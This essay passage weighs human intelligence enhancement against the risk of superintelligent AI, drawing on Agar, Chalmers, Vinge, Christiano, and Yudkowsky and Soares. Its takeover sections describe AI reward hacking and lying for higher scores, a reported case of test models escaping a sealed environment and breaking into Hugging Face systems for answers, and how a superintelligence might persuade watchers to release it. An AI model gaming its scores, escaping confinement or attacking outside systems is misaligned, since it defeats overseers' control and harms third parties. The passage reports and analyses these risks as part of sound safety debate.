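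Agar's argument about values is better. He uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's minds but leave their memories intact. The victims no longer love anyone, and they feel so much better that they try to convert everybody else. Someone who knew this in advance would have good reason to refuse, even though they would be glad afterwards that they had changed. So it isn't enough for transhumanists to say that enhanced people would be happy with the result.

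Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, applies this to everyday attachments, arguing that many of the things people value most depend on having roughly human abilities. Readers care about Jane Austen's novels because of what the novels reveal about human beings, and couples care about relating to each other in distinctively human ways. A mind thousands of times more capable might not care about either.

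One objection is that children also lose interest in their toys, and nobody thinks they should refuse to grow up. Agar answers that most children want to become adults and will, which gives their future adult selves some authority over their present choices. An adult who doesn't expect to become posthuman has no future posthuman self with that authority.

The legal scholar John Danaher asked Agar why the change couldn't be gradual, with each stage closely linked to the last. Agar replied that dementia can be gradual too, and people still want to prevent it. This shows that reaching a bad outcome gradually doesn't make it acceptable, but not that radical enhancement is a bad outcome, since dementia takes abilities away while enhancement adds them. Agar doesn't claim that posthumans or chimpanzees are inferior to humans, but his own values would make it wrong for him to become either.

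That leaves room for people with other values, such as someone who most wants to understand physics and might reasonably give up Austen for it. The review of Agar's book adds that minds too brilliant for today's problems could find harder ones to enjoy. Agar may be right that most people would lose more than they gained, but he can't rule out that some would have good reasons to choose enhancement.

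People may also experience a loss of values as a loss of self, whatever philosophers decide about survival. *Enhancement and Identity* explains that philosophers treat surviving and keeping the same picture of yourself as separate, but psychological research finds the line between them blurred. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* suggests that if you woke up one day no longer caring about the people you love, you might in an important sense no longer be yourself, even if you were still numerically the same person.

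Brennan proposes spreading the changes over many generations. Each generation would be only moderately enhanced compared with the one before, and children would get many of the accumulated changes before birth or in infancy, before they had formed adult values or lasting memories. This avoids the problem of surviving radical enhancement, because no one person would undergo it. With a new generation every 25 years, however, 49 rounds would take over 1,200 years. Brennan admits that this will disappoint transhumanists, most of whom would die long before the benefits arrived.

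Brennan allows one exception, for an unenhanced adult who wants to catch up with a society that has moved far ahead. Such a person could choose radical enhancement after a full assessment and proper consent. Brennan still compares the choice to voluntary euthanasia, because the old self might not survive it.

Agar makes an exception too. He accepts that radical enhancement might be worth the risk to someone whose only alternative was a greater chance of death, just as it makes sense to jump out of a car heading for a cliff, even though the jump might kill you. He would still prefer to survive as a moderately enhanced human if he could.

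## Could humanity survive, and would enhancement help?

Humanity could survive superintelligence, but enhancing people is unlikely to save it unless AI development stops or slows dramatically for several decades. It would probably take 35 to 55 years to raise one generation of much more intelligent people and give them time to make AI safe. Some of the people who most want to enhance humans agree that stopping the race to build superintelligent AI has to come first.

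### Four outcomes and three kinds of survivor

Chalmers describes four outcomes for people in a world with superintelligence. They could die out (extinction), live apart from the machines (isolation), live among them as lesser beings (inferiority) or become superintelligent themselves (integration). Which of these count as survival depends on whether "humanity" means the biological species, the people alive today or the things people value.

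| Outcome | What would have to be true | Species survives? | People alive today survive? | Human values survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI kills people or takes what they need to live, and nobody can stop it | No | No | Only if AI holds them |
| Isolation | AI leaves people enough land and energy and rarely interferes | Yes | Yes | Yes, among people |
| Inferiority | AI shares the world with people and tolerates or looks after them | Yes | Yes | As far as AI allows |
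| Integration | Enhancement or uploading works, and whoever holds power lets people use it | Only if some people stay biological | Only if they are still the same people afterwards | Only if they last through the changes |

An AI could cause human extinction without hating people. Chalmers gives the example of one that values scientific progress but doesn't care whether humans exist. It would have no reason to leave people any land or energy that it could use for research.

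Chalmers thinks that trying to isolate a superintelligence by sealing it inside a simulated world would almost certainly fail. Anyone who watched the simulation would let information out, and a superintelligence that understood human psychology could persuade its watchers to release it. Vinge argues that speed would also help an AI escape. If the people confining it thought a million times more slowly than it did, it would have about 19,000 years to plan its escape during one week of their time. Isolation would therefore last only if the AI chose to stay away. Chalmers still recommends testing early, weaker AI in simulated worlds, where people would have some time to study it.

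Chalmers prefers integration because people would then be the machines' equals. He thinks inferiority may be unworkable when AI runs much faster than people, and that it could make human lives much less significant.

Whether humanity survives in a given future can depend on which of the three meanings of "humanity" is used. If everyone uploaded, and uploading preserves the person, the species would be gone although nobody had died. If an AI kept a few thousand people in a reserve, the species would survive but almost everyone alive today would not. A 55-year pause in AI development might save the species, but today's 40-year-olds would be 95 when it ended. Someone who hopes to live long enough to upload may therefore oppose such a pause, while someone who cares mainly about the species would welcome it.

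### Current warnings about AI takeover

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) explains that he means AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military. He thinks many people might well die during the takeover or soon afterwards. Even if nobody died, he would regard it as the end of human self-determination, so he would also count some forms of human inferiority to AI as a disaster.

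Christiano's main reason is that companies train AI models to get high scores, and the models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) describes his main example, which OpenAI disclosed in July. During a cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers.

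Christiano thinks the break-in followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, with two large exceptions: the models didn't treat people as obstacles or try to seize full control. The break-in shows that models will attack outside systems to get a better score, but not that they will try to gain power over people. Christiano worries that a more capable model with the same habit might treat people as obstacles to a better score.

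He also expects AI to speed up AI research. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he says that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he now puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though with low confidence.

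Christiano says any figure for the risk of takeover is a subjective opinion. He compares the risk to a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but hopes it is much lower because they won't build it that way. In September, according to Infobae, he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. These figures are compatible with the coin-flip estimate because they weren't limited to the fastest possible path.

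Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the risk that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity at 10–20%. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed (2026) that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

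Jensen Huang, who led the chip company Nvidia, called a 10% estimate from Hinton "not grounded on science". He is right that nobody has measured the risk, but this doesn't show that it is small. Infobae also reports that, according to the technology site Gizmodo, some safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that.

Lawfare, a site about law and national security, makes a more useful criticism in its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The review says the case for extinction depends on three open questions: how hard AI is to align, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. A smaller disaster before then, for example, might persuade governments to act in time.

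Suppose extinction requires alignment to fail, the AI to win and nobody to step in beforehand. If each has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the risk is 73%. If each has a 50% chance, the risk is 12.5%, which is within Hinton's range. People can therefore disagree widely about the total risk even if they all think every step is possible.

### The case for enhancing humans first

Vinge hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, partly because people could take part in the change themselves. The best outcome he could imagine was for humans to become their own successors and treat unaltered people kindly. Even after he gave up hope that amplification would be safer, he thought it might give people more options.

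Chalmers advises enhancing or emulating people before building other kinds of AI, if possible, because they would start with human values. But he thinks stopping research on other kinds of AI is probably unrealistic. If one of those is developed first, he recommends giving it values that favour humans, going slowly, and making the first systems strongly averse to creating successors. People could then study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next.

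Yudkowsky and Soares want to shut down frontier AI development and then invest in several alternatives. They currently think human enhancement is the most promising. They think alignment is solvable but beyond today's researchers, as they explain in *Why would making humans smarter help?* on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who couldn't distinguish feeling that they had discovered how to make gold from actually knowing how. Unlike the alchemists' mistakes, a mistake with superintelligence might kill everyone.

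They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice their own biases and know when they had really solved a problem. These people would need to be intelligent enough to design a safe superintelligence, but not superintelligent themselves. The website calls humans "pre-aligned" because even the most intelligent people have the same basic social motives as everyone else.

An alternative is to have AI do the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't solve would already be dangerous, and that nobody could reliably check its answer. This objection is weaker if researchers can divide the work into small parts and check each one than if alignment requires one great insight.

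Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement, gives a quick argument for it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025). Making people less intelligent probably wouldn't reduce the risk from AI, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, so making people more intelligent would probably help. He admits this isn't a proof. The argument's first step is also doubtful, because a less intelligent humanity might not be able to build superintelligent AI.

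His better argument is that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones, just as healing a patient takes more knowledge than cutting one open. More brainpower might therefore help people who are trying to make AI safe more than people who don't care about safety. He also suggests that if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, companies would find it harder to justify taking risks with AI to get the same benefits.

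### How long a pause would have to last

The table estimates how long AI development would have to pause for one generation of greatly enhanced children to help.

| Step | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a way to raise intelligence greatly | 5 years | 10 years |
| Wait for the children to grow up and train | 20 years | 25 years |
| Give them time to work on alignment | 10 years | 20 years |
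| Total | 35 years | 55 years |

The figures for developing the method come from an optimistic comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's companion essay on the dangers of enhancement. They are based on funding of perhaps $200 million to $1 billion. Another commenter guesses that even a gain of 20–30 IQ points is about 50 years away, because researchers would want to see one cautiously modified generation grow up healthy before attempting larger changes. The working time in the table is a guess, but Yudkowsky and Soares say enhanced researchers would need years or decades.

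Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But in *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* (2026), Benson-Tilsen points out that nobody has a method that is likely to work, and that each experiment could take months or years. Ten two-year experiments in a row would take 20 years, before anyone used the result to study AI.

If superintelligent AI is two years away at today's pace, delaying it for 35 years would require slowing progress to less than a seventeenth of that pace. A ban with a 2% chance of failing each year would have a 49% chance of lasting 35 years and a 33% chance of lasting 55.

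Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of this. They write on their website that enhancement is not a plan for avoiding death in 2028 or 2032, and that it can't proceed alongside AI development. Many critics also want a pause but disagree with them about what to do during it.

Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement is worth working on even without a guaranteed pause, because nobody should be confident that AI will arrive soon. In his example, enhanced people will make the world safe in 50 years, and extra effort now could cut that to 40. This would reduce risk by the chance that dangerous AI would first arrive during those ten years. If it has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already, the reduction is about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, it is about 1 point.

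If the yearly chance of AI arriving were 25%, however, it would more likely than not arrive within three years, and the benefit would fall to about a thousandth of a percentage point. Someone who saw even a one-in-ten chance that the 5% figure was right would still expect a benefit of about half a percentage point. So the argument is reasonable for a few researchers who are unsure about timing, but enhancement research can't replace work on the AI that companies are building now.

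Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI will arrive soon, mainly because current models seem to get most of their abilities by copying what people have already written. In autumn 2026, AI proved mathematical results that no person had found before, which weakens this argument.

A long pause might make enhancement unnecessary. A commenter in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that alignment is a young field with a small budget that mainly needs more time and money. If so, ordinary researchers could use the 35 years to work on alignment themselves. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that ordinary researchers can't tell a real solution from a false one, a pause without enhancement might only postpone the disaster. Nobody knows which is true, and a long pause would give people time to try both ordinary research and enhancement.

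A shorter pause would not leave time to raise a child, so it could help only people who are already adults. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano wants to pause progress in frontier AI algorithms until security and alignment are good enough to continue. Christiano expects this to be difficult, because someone could steal a powerful AI, or the methods for building it, while its owner was holding it back. Such a pause might last a few years, which is long enough to improve security.

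### What enhanced people might do

Even with enough time, enhanced people might make AI more dangerous. Benson-Tilsen suggests in a companion essay that they could speed up research on AI's abilities more than research on its safety. Abilities are easier to test, many teams can work on them at once, and companies pay well for progress. Suppose safe AI is 40 years away and dangerous AI is 50 years away. If enhanced people double the speed of safety research but triple the speed of research on abilities, dangerous AI will arrive in less than 17 years, before safe AI, which will take 20.

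Intelligence is also easier to measure than wisdom, so enhancement might raise intelligence without raising wisdom. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A commenter adds that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the risks of AI.

Enhanced people might also start with bad values or lose good ones. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that nobody knows how to make a mind, human or AI, much more intelligent while keeping its values the same. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they want only modest enhancement. They would raise intelligence slowly, choose people who were already visibly altruistic, and put them in a well-designed institution. They concede that worrying about a power grab is reasonable.

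These safeguards suit adults much better than embryos. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic, so if the genetic route comes first, society would have to raise the enhanced children before finding out which ones to trust, and those it could not trust would be just as intelligent. The children also would not have agreed to be born for this purpose. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's ideas on ethical grounds. Its comparison with eugenics would be fairest if anyone pressured parents to take part or treated the children mainly as a supply of researchers.

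Work on brain emulation could speed up the AI race it was supposed to make safer, because a company might learn enough about how the brain works to build a new kind of AI long before it could copy a whole person. If it did copy a person, the copy could multiply in hours and start improving itself, which no genetically enhanced person could do. Benson-Tilsen expects emulation to work eventually but considers it very dangerous.

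### The position of unenhanced people

Vinge doubted that amplified humans would be safer than a machine built from scratch, because they would still be human. One of his reviewers warned that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, so the machine might be kinder.

Nicholas Agar fears that unenhanced people would lose moral standing as well as power. Most people think it is permissible to use mice in medical research to save human lives, because humans have a higher moral status. As Brennan explains, radically enhanced people might have a higher status still and be justified in treating ordinary humans as humans now treat animals. Agar concludes that it would be wrong to create such beings.

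This doesn't follow from greater intelligence alone. People with an IQ of 130 don't have more rights than people with an IQ of 100, and a child who gained 7 points through embryo selection wouldn't either. Agar needs a difference large enough to put enhanced people in a new moral category. The philosopher Robert Sparrow suggests some possibilities in *The perils of post-persons* (2012). For example, beings who lived for 100,000 years might think that ordinary humans couldn't hold a thought long enough to reason properly, much as adults think of small children.

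Sparrow thinks it matters more whether enhanced people would sacrifice ordinary humans than whether doing so would be justified. People already treat animals, including apes with sophisticated minds, far worse than most moral theories allow. *Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* replies to Agar that unenhanced people have a reason to prevent enhancement only if it would lead to wrongful harm, and that people whose morals had also been enhanced would be unlikely to cause such harm. This reply requires moral enhancement to work, and no clinic currently offers it. The reply would also be little comfort to anyone harmed by enhanced people who believed they had a good reason.

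The sociologist James Hughes is more hopeful and imagines enhanced and unenhanced people sharing a democracy, though Agar disputes this in *Humanity's End*. Equal votes might protect unenhanced people while they were the majority, or while enhanced people still depended on their work, but neither condition would necessarily last.

### Surviving because AI values people

People might not need to enhance themselves if superintelligent AI cared about them. They would be less capable than the AI, but they could live long, comfortable lives and perhaps choose enhancement later, with its help. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* prefers to leave enhancement until after superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence could develop it much faster and more safely than people could.

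This arrangement could last mainly because an AI has a motive to protect its own goals. An AI that truly valued people would try to keep valuing them and to build successors that did too. But the same motive would make bad values just as persistent, so developers might have only one chance to get the values right.

Small mistakes in those values could also matter a great deal. Chalmers warns that an AI with the goal of satisfying human desires might change the desires instead. It could, for example, make people content with almost nothing. An AI that valued all conscious life equally might decide that the resources one human needs could support many other minds.

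Robin Hanson argues that whether AI obeys the law matters more than whether it shares human values. People live safely among strangers with very different values because everyone relies on the same courts and property rights. Chalmers replies that a much more powerful AI would have little reason to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. Hanson's idea is more promising if many AIs of similar power need the law to protect them from one another. Even then, people would be safe only if the AIs couldn't easily agree to exclude people from that protection.

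Vinge recalls I. J. Good proposing a rule: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A superintelligence might follow it if it thought it could one day meet something more powerful than itself. Vinge likes the idea but admits that most of his friends don't believe it, because it is hard to say what the superintelligence would gain.

In his 2010 talk, Vinge suggested a more practical motive for keeping humans alive. Biological humans might survive a disaster that destroyed the machines, so a sensible superintelligence would keep them as a backup. That might save the species, but it wouldn't protect most people alive today, because a backup could consist of a few isolated villages.
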